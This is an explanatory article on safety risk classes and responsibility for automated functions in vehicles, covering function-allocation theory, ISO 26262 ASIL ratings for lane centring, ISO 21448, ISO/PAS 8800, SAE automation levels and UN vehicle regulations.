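# Risk classes for AI in cars, aircraft, ships and trains, and who answers for each vehicle function

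## Risk classes, vehicle functions and kinds of responsibility

Automated systems in cars, aircraft, ships and trains now do much of the work that drivers, pilots, deck officers and train crews used to do, and some of these vehicles run with nobody at the controls. Before a vehicle with such systems may operate around people, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. How much evidence they need usually depends on a risk class, a category that regulators or standards bodies assign to a system, function or operation to set how strict its safety requirements are. Several classification schemes sort vehicles by how much of the work a person still does, so the class also affects who is responsible for safety while a machine is steering.

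Each mode of transport developed under its own regulators and has its own schemes, some of which predate the current use of AI. The schemes share a small vocabulary from safety engineering and a body of theory about how to divide work between people and machines.

### Hazard, risk and why regulators use classes

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and harm as damage or injury. Brakes that fade on a long descent are a hazard, and the damage and injuries from the resulting collision are the harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with probability, and the simplest formula multiplies them: R = P × S. A failure that happens once in 10,000 trips and kills 0.1 people on average carries the same risk as one that happens once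 in a million trips and kills ten.

The probability of harm depends on exposure and controllability. Exposure is how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. For a failed headlight, that is mostly when driving at night. Controllability is how likely the people involved, usually the driver, are to be able to avoid harm once something goes wrong. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, combines both with severity to set its classes.

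A regulator could set one limit on R and ask every maker to calculate it afresh for every product. One obstacle is that for software the number P mostly does not exist. Engineers can measure how fast a bearing wears out, but a program fails because of a design error that was there from the first day. For that reason, Yu and colleagues report, aviation's software guidance treats its failure rate as impossible to quantify. A class avoids this problem because it is based on what would happen if the software failed. The regulator then uses the class to fix how much work the engineers must put into keeping errors out, including how many reviews they hold, which tests they run and how independent the checkers are. The maker can also know the class before the design is finished, and two makers of the same kind of product get the same treatment.

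Risk classes lose some precision. They usually apply to one hazard or one function at a time, but a hundred hazards that each occur once in a billion hours add up to one occurrence every ten million hours. Yu and colleagues therefore want assessors to check the whole system as well as each hazard. Severity and probability scales also differ between industries, so "moderate" may not mean the same thing on a railway as in a cockpit.

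### Five functions at a pedestrian crossing

A learner driver approaches a pedestrian crossing with an instructor beside her who has a second brake pedal. She sees a man with a pushchair at the kerb (sensing), judges that he means to cross (interpreting), decides to stop rather than slow down (deciding) and presses the brake (acting). These four functions make up the driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and responding to them. The instructor acts as backup, keeping his foot above the second pedal in case she misses the man or misreads him.

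Standing by is more work than it looks. To catch the learner's mistake, the instructor has to see the man too, guess what the man will do and judge the stopping distance. The instructor can act only after she has failed to, when there is less road left. He performs three of her four functions continuously and has to take over the fourth at short notice.

### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which of these tasks people perform and which machines perform. Its theory began in air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), ten American psychologists considered what people and machines should each do in a future control system. They listed eleven abilities and judged people better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years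 and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They qualified these judgments by saying that nobody could foresee what engineers might one day build.

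Taken literally, the list assigns each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. At the crossing, the learner would still see and judge, and a machine would finely control the brake pressure, roughly as in a car with anti-lock brakes.

Fitts and his colleagues counted monitoring among the worst work situations for keeping a person alert. They also noted that somebody who has to take over in an emergency must already understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. They concluded that, in general, machines should monitor people. They cited the railways as a precedent, where people had long kept traffic moving while mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

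A list of this kind puts every function wholly on one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely controlled undersea vehicles, where a person and a computer share one job, and they ranked the ways of sharing on a scale of ten levels. In the form in which later researchers usually give it, the scale runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
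2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that one if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then reports to the person.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It selects and acts without regard to the person.

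The step from level 5 to level 6 is important for responsibility. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a person agrees to it, but at level 6 a person who is too distracted or slow to object has in effect agreed.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension to the scale by distinguishing four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A collision warning in a car is highly automated in the first two stages and leaves the last two to the driver. An emergency brake takes over all four for about a second. The stages match the first four functions at the crossing. Standing by has no stage and appears only in the levels, for instance as the veto at level 6. The SAE levels, defined for cars by the engineering society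 SAE International, are a related scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens intended the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but it is doubtful that it can serve as one. In an exchange with their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning share his suspicion that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. The model works better as a vocabulary for describing a system, which is mostly what a regulator needs from it.

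### The objection from changed work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the premise behind the approach, which is substitution, the idea that a designer can hand a person's task to a machine and leave the rest of the person's job unchanged. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, they would ask "How do we make them get along together?"

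If a machine replaces the learner at the crossing, the instructor's assigned task is still to watch and brake if necessary. But the learner makes a mistake every few minutes, and the machine perhaps one a month. After some weeks the instructor will have stopped expecting mistakes and will be out of practice with the brake, so he will do the same task less well.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had found the same problem in industrial plants, where automation may expand the difficulties with the human operator instead of removing them. As Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the ironies in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, designers bring in a machine because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing the job well. The person also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often without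 much support.

Their example from transport is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the aircraft software to smooth over its differences from earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots who moved to it needed no further training. Pilots and airlines did not know that the software existed. In two fatal accidents it forced the nose down, and the crews had never been able to practise a response. Because the case is partly one of concealment, it does not prove that openly introduced automation has the same effect, but it does show that pilots cannot be relied on to take over when nobody has prepared them to do so.

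De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They point out that theories of cooperation between people and machines do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test. They add that the psychologists of 1951 had already warned about failures of monitoring and about pilots losing their manual skill by relying on the autopilot. However, they also report that Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

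It seems right that somebody still has to allocate the functions, because an engineer cannot write "getting along" into a specification. But this defence does not address what the objection implies for risk classes. A scheme that puts a system in a lower class because a person can step in relies on an ability that the system itself may weaken. Controllability, which is supposed to help measure the automation's risk, then depends partly on that automation. One response is to design systems so that people keep the ability to step in. A design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody can sustain awareness passively.

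### Who answers for what

Allocating a function determines who performs it, but not who is responsible for it, and there are several kinds of responsibility. Suppose the learner doesn't see the man with the pushchair, the instructor stamps on the second brake pedal, and the car still doesn't stop in time.

Both people in the car had operational responsibility, the duty to perform or supervise a function safely while the vehicle is in use. The learner was responsible for driving and the instructor for supervising her. The driving school had the operator's duty. An operator here is the person or organisation that puts the vehicle into service, such as an airline, a shipping company or a robotaxi firm, though older writing on human factors uses the word for whoever sits at the controls. The school had to maintain the car, train the instructor, and keep beginners off roads that were too hard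 for them. The company that made the second pedal had a duty to design it safely. In many jurisdictions that duty continues after the sale, because a maker that learns of a dangerous defect has to act on it.

Liability is the legal obligation to pay damages or face punishment once harm has occurred. It often follows from a breach of one of the other duties, but either can occur without the other. In Germany, the keeper of a car owes damages to the people it injures even if the keeper did nothing wrong. An instructor who dozes through an uneventful lesson has failed in his operational responsibility but owes no damages.

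Automation complicates operational responsibility in particular, because a computer can steer a vehicle but cannot owe anyone a duty. When a computer takes over the steering, responsibility either stays with a person, who now supervises, or moves to a company. If the rules provide for neither, nobody is responsible for the function while the vehicle is moving, even if some parties are found liable afterwards. Yu and colleagues put responsibility for a system first among the questions to settle before anyone develops or deploys it. They also include the public authorities and private firms that run roads, signals and airports among those who share responsibility for the safety of the whole transport system.

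### What a learned function changes

All of this applies to a machine that follows rules an engineer wrote down, and several of the schemes in use assume that kind of machine. For a learned function, engineers instead write a training procedure that adjusts many numbers until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Fitts and his colleagues reserved inductive reasoning for people because nobody had built a machine that could do it, but training is a form of induction.

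The requirements for a system that learns from examples are partly contained in its data. An engineer can specify the wheel speed at which an ordinary brake controller must open a valve, and within how many milliseconds, and a tester can check the program against each requirement. Nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like as precisely, so engineers collect pictures, people label them, and the collection serves as the specification. It contains requirements that nobody stated and lacks others that nobody thought of. For example, if no picture shows a man half hidden behind a mattress he is carrying, then in effect nobody has required the system to recognise him.

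The detector can also make errors without a fault. Conventional safety analysis looks for broken parts or for programs that depart from their requirements. When the detector misses the man with the mattress, the camera is working, the chip computes correctly and the program runs as its developers wrote it.

Engineers had given up on estimating the probability P for software, but Yu and colleagues note that a learned component performs statistically and so does have a failure probability, which testers can try to estimate. If the component fails on a fraction p of independent test cases, the chance of seeing n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p lies below some limit, a tester needs this chance to drop below 0.05 when p equals the limit. That takes about 3 divided by the limit in failure-free cases, which is three thousand for a limit of one in a thousand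 and three million for one in a million. The result holds only for situations like those in the test, so it gives no assurance about inputs that nobody considered in training, which Yu and colleagues expect to cause many of the hazards.

Duplication, the standard remedy for unreliable hardware, is also less effective for neural networks. Two sensors seldom fail at the same moment, but two networks trained on the same poor data may well miss the same person. Yu and colleagues suggest a different kind of check, such as a conventional monitor alongside the network, and two ways to reduce what the learned component has to do. The first is to simplify its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. An airport people mover on a closed guideway faces far less variety than a car on a motorway, which faces far less than a car in a city street. The second is to limit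 its role, either by using it for perception but not control, or by having a person ready to take over, like the driving instructor with a second pedal.

Risk classes apply to learned components better than the accompanying evidence requirements do. A class based on consequences can stay the same, because how badly a car injures a pedestrian at a crossing does not depend on how engineers built its detector. But in conventional schemes, a high class typically requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. For a learned detector, much of the requirement was never written, and no single piece of code does the detecting. Such a scheme can therefore classify the detector sensibly but require evidence that its makers cannot produce.

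## ISO 26262: how a driver who can intervene lowers a car's risk class

ISO 26262 is a risk-class scheme that carmakers and their suppliers apply voluntarily to the electronics and software in road vehicles. It does not cover machine learning. Its classes, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A, the least strict, to D. Below A is QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality controls are enough. The class determines how strictly engineers must work, which for software includes writing safety requirements, verifying each unit, and testing the assembled program, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes.

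An ASIL is assigned to a hazard, and the parts that could cause the hazard inherit it. Engineers pick one function, list the ways it could malfunction, and imagine each malfunction in many driving situations. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) did this for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, using a generic system that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The report identified five hazards and 48 driving situations, and rated the hazards in those situations on three scales.

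### Three scales and one table

Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive).

Exposure is rated from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). The rating does not include the likelihood of the malfunction itself. A situation that takes up more than 10 per cent of operating time is E4, and one that takes up between 1 and 10 per cent is E3.

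Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of C2: at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users "are usually able to avoid harm". The share who may fail to avoid harm changes by a factor of ten between neighbouring classes, so C1 needs about 99 per cent to succeed, and anything below 90 per cent is C3. These figures are less precise than they look because, as Electronic Design points out, the standard does not specify which drivers make up the 90 per cent or how often "usually" is. Exposure also varies with place, since a bridge in Manitoba has black ice far more often than one in Florida.

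The engineers then look up the class:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

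Half of the 36 combinations come out as QM and only one as D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. (The shortcut works only within the table, because a hazard rated 0 on any scale needs no ASIL.)

The class numbers can be added because each step stands for a factor of about ten. Each step up in exposure makes the dangerous situation about ten times as common, and each step toward lower controllability makes it about ten times as likely that nobody averts the harm. Adding the numbers therefore multiplies the probabilities, as adding logarithms does, and a step in severity counts as much as a tenfold increase in probability. The sum is a coarse form of R = P × S that leaves out the probability that the electronics malfunction,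 which the requirements attached to the class are meant to keep small.

Even a deadly hazard can end up with a low class. Becker and colleagues rate the hazard of a lane-centring system steering too little and letting the car drift out of its lane. Above 130 km/h on a motorway the hazard is only ASIL A, while between 100 and 130 km/h it is B, because cars spend less time at the higher speed. ISO 26262 compensates by requiring engineers to give each hazard the strictest class it gets in any situation, which here is B.

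### Unwanted steering on a motorway

Suppose a fault in a lane-centring system pulls a car to the right at 120 km/h. The car may hit a roadside post, so severity is rated S3. Cars spend well over a tenth of their time at motorway speeds, so exposure is rated E4. Those two ratings add up to 7, and the risk class then depends on controllability.

If the pull is weak, the driver has both hands on the wheel, and 95 drivers out of 100 would correct it, the hazard is rated C2, the sum is 9, and the class is ASIL C. If 99 out of 100 would correct it, the rating would be C1 and the class ASIL B. If the driver has grown used to the system and is reading messages, so that only 20 in 100 would react in time, the rating is C3, the sum is 10, and the class rises to ASIL D. A car with no driver or steering wheel is also rated C3 and ASIL D, because the scale goes no higher. The danger is greater, though,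 because nobody is there to prevent the 20 crashes in 100 that inattentive drivers would have prevented.

The ratings by Becker and colleagues change in a similar way along SAE's scale of driving automation. At Level 1 a system steers or controls speed, at Level 2 it does both, and in either case a driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system drives, and a fallback user, who need not watch the road, must take over when the system asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the car needs no human help, and at Level 5 this holds on any road. With an attentive driver, too little steering is rated C1 and ASIL B. The rating rises to ASIL D for a Level 2 driver who has stopped paying attention, and stays there from Level 3 upward. At Level 3 the fallback user's duty to take over does not lower the rating, because an alert may come too late for a sudden fault. Unexpected loss of the system, a badly executed handover,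 and interference with the car's other systems go from B to D in the same way.

The fifth hazard, too much steering, is rated D even at Level 1 with an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018, appendices volume) rates it C3 at motorway speed, where a hard swerve leaves almost no time to react. The driver lowers the class only for faults that develop slowly enough for the driver to react. An engineer could cap the steering force so that a driver can always overpower it, but the cap would then have to meet the strict requirement.

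Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 twice because they did not believe that the driver would always be watching. Owners' manuals tell drivers to pay attention, but reports of misuse had accumulated. According to one study, a disengaged driver responds by steering about 700 milliseconds after a warning, while other studies found that refocusing on the road takes around 10 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car covers 23 metres in the shorter time and 333 in the longer. Becker and colleagues gave the engaged rating, and so the B, only to systems designed to ensure that the driver stays engaged, and gave a D to systems that merely expect attention.

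That is a sensible answer to the worry that automation erodes the driver's ability to intervene, the ability that lowers its risk class. The maker has to justify counting on the driver, and the sensors that watch the driver become safety equipment with their own requirements. Even C1 may be too generous. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* gives a lower-bound estimate that about one silent failure in a hundred takes the car off the road before the driver takes over, which is already the limit of C1.

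### What the electronics inherit from the driver

At C1, the driver fails to control one steering fault in a hundred. Without a driver, nobody would control any of them, so the fault would have to happen a hundred times less often to keep the risk the same. The two steps from ASIL B to D correspond roughly to that factor. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview from the German research organisation, mentions a factor of ten per ASIL step as one option for weighting malfunctions, and warns that worst cases often determine the class.

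So when a designer assigns steering to the machine, the car loses the driver as the safety measure that used to catch steering mistakes. This loss is easy to overlook because the driver was never listed as a part, and no supplier had to prove that the driver would catch those mistakes.

Without a driver who can intervene, the rest of the car has to take over that role. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes what happens when a maker equips an existing model with an automated driving system, which can perform the whole driving task without a human watching. The steering and brakes were built to risk classes that were acceptable because a human driver could intervene. They now have to meet stricter classes, and engineers have to analyse them again, at higher cost.

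Without a driver, a system can also no longer switch off safely when it detects a fault. In a car with an attentive driver, it can sound a warning and stop steering. Becker and colleagues call this design fail-safe, and two controllers that check each other may be enough for it. Without a driver, a loss of steering control is itself an ASIL D hazard. The system then needs enough spare sensors, computers and power to keep steering after the first fault, at least until the car reaches a safe state, such as standing still on the hard shoulder.

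The ASIL of a component in a driverless car still depends on severity and exposure, so Electronic Design goes too far in concluding that every safety-related component would have to be ASIL D. A driverless shuttle at walking pace on a track without pedestrians might cause only light injuries (S1), which with E4 and C3 gives ASIL B. But if the vehicle uses motorways or drives among pedestrians, its steering will be ASIL D.

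Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for rating controllability at Levels 4 and 5, and chose C3 as the most cautious value. The standard's definition of controllability covers the "persons involved", so in principle it includes a pedestrian who jumps aside, but not anything the car does itself.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "transferability" in place of the driver's reaction. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a maker of self-driving trucks. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback mechanism and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. Its classes run from T0 to T3, parallel to C0 to C3, and each holds only for stated faults and conditions. Engineers would compare the class intended by the design with the class that tests support. A truck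 that can pull onto the hard shoulder might be designed for T1, but where the shoulder is blocked it can only stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. The maker would then have to qualify the claim, test more, or exclude such roads from the operational design domain. A second measure, predictability, is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

Shinde and colleagues offer these measures as supplements to the existing process. They would give engineers something to report where the C scale can go no higher. They are a weaker reason for lowering an ASIL than a driver who can intervene, because the driver is independent of the electronics and a fallback is part of them. If a good fallback lowered the class, engineers would be relaxing the requirements on some of the car's electronics because they trusted the rest.

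A controllability rating also bears on who answers for the function. An engineer who assigns C1 assumes that the driver will correct the fault, and so makes correcting it part of the driver's operational responsibility. The driver has no say in the rating and will probably never see it. ISO 26262 does not settle liability, but every class below D for a dangerous and common situation depends on a similar assumption about somebody in or near the car.

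### When nothing has failed

A car can also be dangerous without a fault. For example, road workers may move the lanes but leave the old markings faintly visible, and in low sun the camera may pick out the old line. The lane-centring system then follows that line towards the barrier, as designed. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so its analysis excludes this hazard. It excludes the detector that misses a man behind a mattress for the same reason.

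ISO (2022) addresses such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise because the system is underspecified or does not perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on old paint, that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. They then improve the system or restrict where it may operate, test it in known dangerous scenarios, and drive or simulate enough to find some they did not know of.

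Becker and colleagues listed 211 potential faults in and around the lane-centring system. A later report for the U.S. Department of Transportation instead identified triggering events and remedies for them, by applying a preliminary version of ISO 21448 to lane centring and lane changing in a Level 3 car on a highway.

Under ISO 21448, engineers again consider severity, exposure and controllability, but they use them to judge whether a hazard needs further work, not to assign it a letter. The maker then sets an acceptance criterion, such as the highest tolerable rate of a certain kind of incident. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the diagrams in the standard contain a fourth factor, "occurrence", the probability of meeting a triggering condition while the function is in use. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448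 also uses "risk" and "acceptance criterion" for several different things without specifying the meaning in each case. Two makers could therefore follow it faithfully and accept quite different risks, an inconsistency that risk classes were supposed to prevent.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning in an annex, while ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is entirely about AI, mainly machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. It therefore covers both the faults that ISO 26262 addresses and the shortcomings that ISO 21448 addresses.

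As far as published accounts show, ISO/PAS 8800 assigns no risk classes. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied it to a learned estimate of a battery's charge. The engineers work through ISO 26262 as usual and allocate some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies from that point. For a learned lane detector in a driverless car, the hazard analysis might yield a requirement not to lose the lane, at ASIL D. The requirement keeps that class when it is allocated to the detector, and ISO/PAS 8800 changes only how the developers show that they have met it.

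According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers base the requirements for the AI system itself on the allocated safety requirements, the functional requirements, a definition of the inputs the system can encounter, the safety properties it should have, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The work is iterative, so a weakness found on the road leads to new requirements and new data. Much of the checking moves from the program code to the data and the tools.

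ASIL D does not specify how many camera images the detector may misread, and working that out is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and says that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. One misread image in a thousand is probably harmless if the others correct it, but thirty in a row at motorway speed are not. The tolerable number depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and the software that combines them.

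Fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular task, also changes a network's internal numbers and so invalidates earlier proofs about its behaviour, according to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024). A supplier therefore cannot validate a general-purpose network once and sell it to every carmaker as a checked part, as it might a brake valve. There is even less guidance for language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's aims match what people want of it. The paper judges both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models, whose slow responses are a further hazard in a moving vehicle.

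### Crossing the use of AI with how well engineers can assure it

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the parent standard for safety-related electronics in industry. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from outside the car industry, considers how AI could fit into that family of standards, which mostly do not cover AI and in some cases forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. The report's more general scheme sorts each application along two axes.

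One axis is the usage level, which describes how close the AI comes to the safety function:

- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically, like a network that triggers emergency braking.
- **A2:** the AI is part of such a system but cannot decide, for instance because it only diagnoses faults.
- **B1 and B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system. B1 applies if the resulting function can decide automatically and B2 if it cannot.
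- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly. A learned driving program that brakes late makes the emergency brake work more often.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it, like a music recommender that runs on its own computer.

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to assure the AI's safety. They can develop and review Class I AI under existing safety standards. Class II AI also needs additional methods, which are available. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

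| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | existing safety standards | existing standards plus additional requirements | no known way to reduce the risk enough |
| D | existing safety standards | existing safety standards | existing safety standards |

The scheme requires AI at levels A1 to C to finish learning before it goes into use, and allows AI to keep learning in service only at level D.

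The technical report's table has a separate row for each usage level, but in Class II the rows from A1 to C all contain the same words, "appropriate set of requirements". The report leaves the choice of requirements for each level to its later chapters and to the engineers. The table therefore makes far fewer distinctions than its two axes suggest, and the report presents it only as an example of a classification.

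The grid shows whether engineers know how to produce the evidence. Unlike the ASIL table, it leaves out severity, exposure and controllability, so it does not measure how dangerous a failure would be. The learned lane detector of a driverless car would be ASIL D for the steering hazard, A1 for its use and Class II at best. ASIL D sets how much evidence its makers must produce, and Class II means they will have to work out part of the method themselves. If the detector were Class III, they would have to produce just as much evidence, but nobody would know how.

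A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC's entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the committee registered the requirements as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI describes the scope as unchanged, so the series will again cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The main change is that engineers will be able to claim they meet its requirements, whereas a technical report only provides information.

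## UN vehicle rules: driver assistance, automation with a fallback user, automation without one

ISO 26262 rates how well the person in a car can step in, but it does not define that person's role. Engineers and lawmakers mostly use SAE J3016 to define it. This standard, which SAE International first published in 2014, sorts driving automation into six levels by who performs which part of the driving task. UN vehicle rules have turned some of these roles into legal categories with their own safety requirements.

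### The six SAE levels

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | driver | driver | driver |
| 1 | driver and system, one each | driver | driver |
| 2 | system | driver | driver |
| 3 | system | system | fallback user |
| 4 | system | system | system |
| 5 | system | system | system |

The levels cover only sustained control, so a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0. Levels 3 and 4 are limited to the system's operational design domain, while Level 5 is not.

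The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must watch the road and be ready to step in, while a Level 3 driver could read a book until the system asks them to take over. Driving hands-free does not make a system Level 3, since some Level 2 systems allow it on motorways as long as the driver keeps watching the road.

The levels in the table do not measure how much harm a system could do or how well it drives. A driverless shuttle at walking pace is Level 4 and a car with lane centring at 130 km/h is Level 2, although a fault in the car is far more likely to kill somebody. J3016 assigns levels by design intent, so a prototype that its makers intend to run without a driver is Level 4 even if it still brakes when there are only shadows ahead.

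### Objections to the levels

The automation levels, numbered 0 to 5, look like a ranking, and people misread them. A driver can easily take Level 2 to mean that the car nearly drives itself. Specialists can also get the levels wrong. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by Covington lawyers on Inside Global Tech, lists UN Regulation 157 among the rules for lower-level driver assistance, although that regulation covers a Level 3 system, whose users may stop watching the road.

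One trip can also involve several levels. A driver might reverse out of the drive at Level 0, follow traffic through town on adaptive cruise control at Level 1, switch on lane centring at Level 2, let a Level 3 feature take over in a motorway jam, and leave the car to park itself at Level 4. J3016 assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car, but the driver still has to know at every moment which tasks are theirs.

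Makers also choose their system's level. J3016 contains no test for it, because the level depends on what the maker designed the system to do. A company whose system can handle nearly all driving may call it Level 2 and leave the driver answerable for everything the system does.

SAE replies that its levels are descriptive rather than normative, and technical rather than legal. Their stated purposes include clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide what their rules should cover. This answers the complaint that the levels do not measure safety, since SAE never claimed that they did. It is a weaker answer to criticism of the labels, because lawmakers have used the levels much as SAE intended, and a label that decides which law applies is no longer only descriptive.

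SAE appears to have last revised the document in April 2021. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, still cited that edition in February 2026.

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed together while a driver supervises. This corresponds to Level 2 on the SAE scale, which the regulation's introduction, published on EUR-Lex, mentions. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only it can handle every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain without the driver's input. An assistance system never replaces the driver, so there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

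This leaves the driver with monitoring, which Fitts and his colleagues ranked among the worst tasks for keeping a person alert. Bocharov's (2021) slides on Level 2 systems list benefits that regulators could hope for, such as drivers keeping a proper distance and staying within the speed limit. They also list drivers' disengagement from the driving task, along with speeding, among the main causes of accidents. Assistance may well reduce speeding but increase disengagement. To limit disengagement, Regulation 171 requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged and to warn a driver who is not.

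An authority can refuse to approve an automated system that is not good enough to drive alone, but the division between assistance and automation does not force the maker of a very capable system to apply for approval as an automated system. The maker can stay under Regulation 171, and the driver then keeps the responsibility.

### Regulation 157, a narrow rule for Level 3

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first UN rule to let a driver stop watching the road. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. The system must keep driving safely during those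 ten seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres.

The rule shows how a takeover can work, but it covers only one kind of system on one kind of road, so robotaxis in cities needed a different rule.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving systems. Their technical content is largely the same. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech, GTRs are non-binding templates, and each country decides whether and how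 to put them into its own law.

Regulation 185 was still a draft after the vote, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) may leave the impression that it had become law. In its formal notice to the members on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties notify their disagreement within six months, by the end of January 2027. If the agreement had sixty parties, it would take thirteen objections to stop the regulation. The regulation will enter into force on the day it is adopted, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they do not intend to apply it yet.

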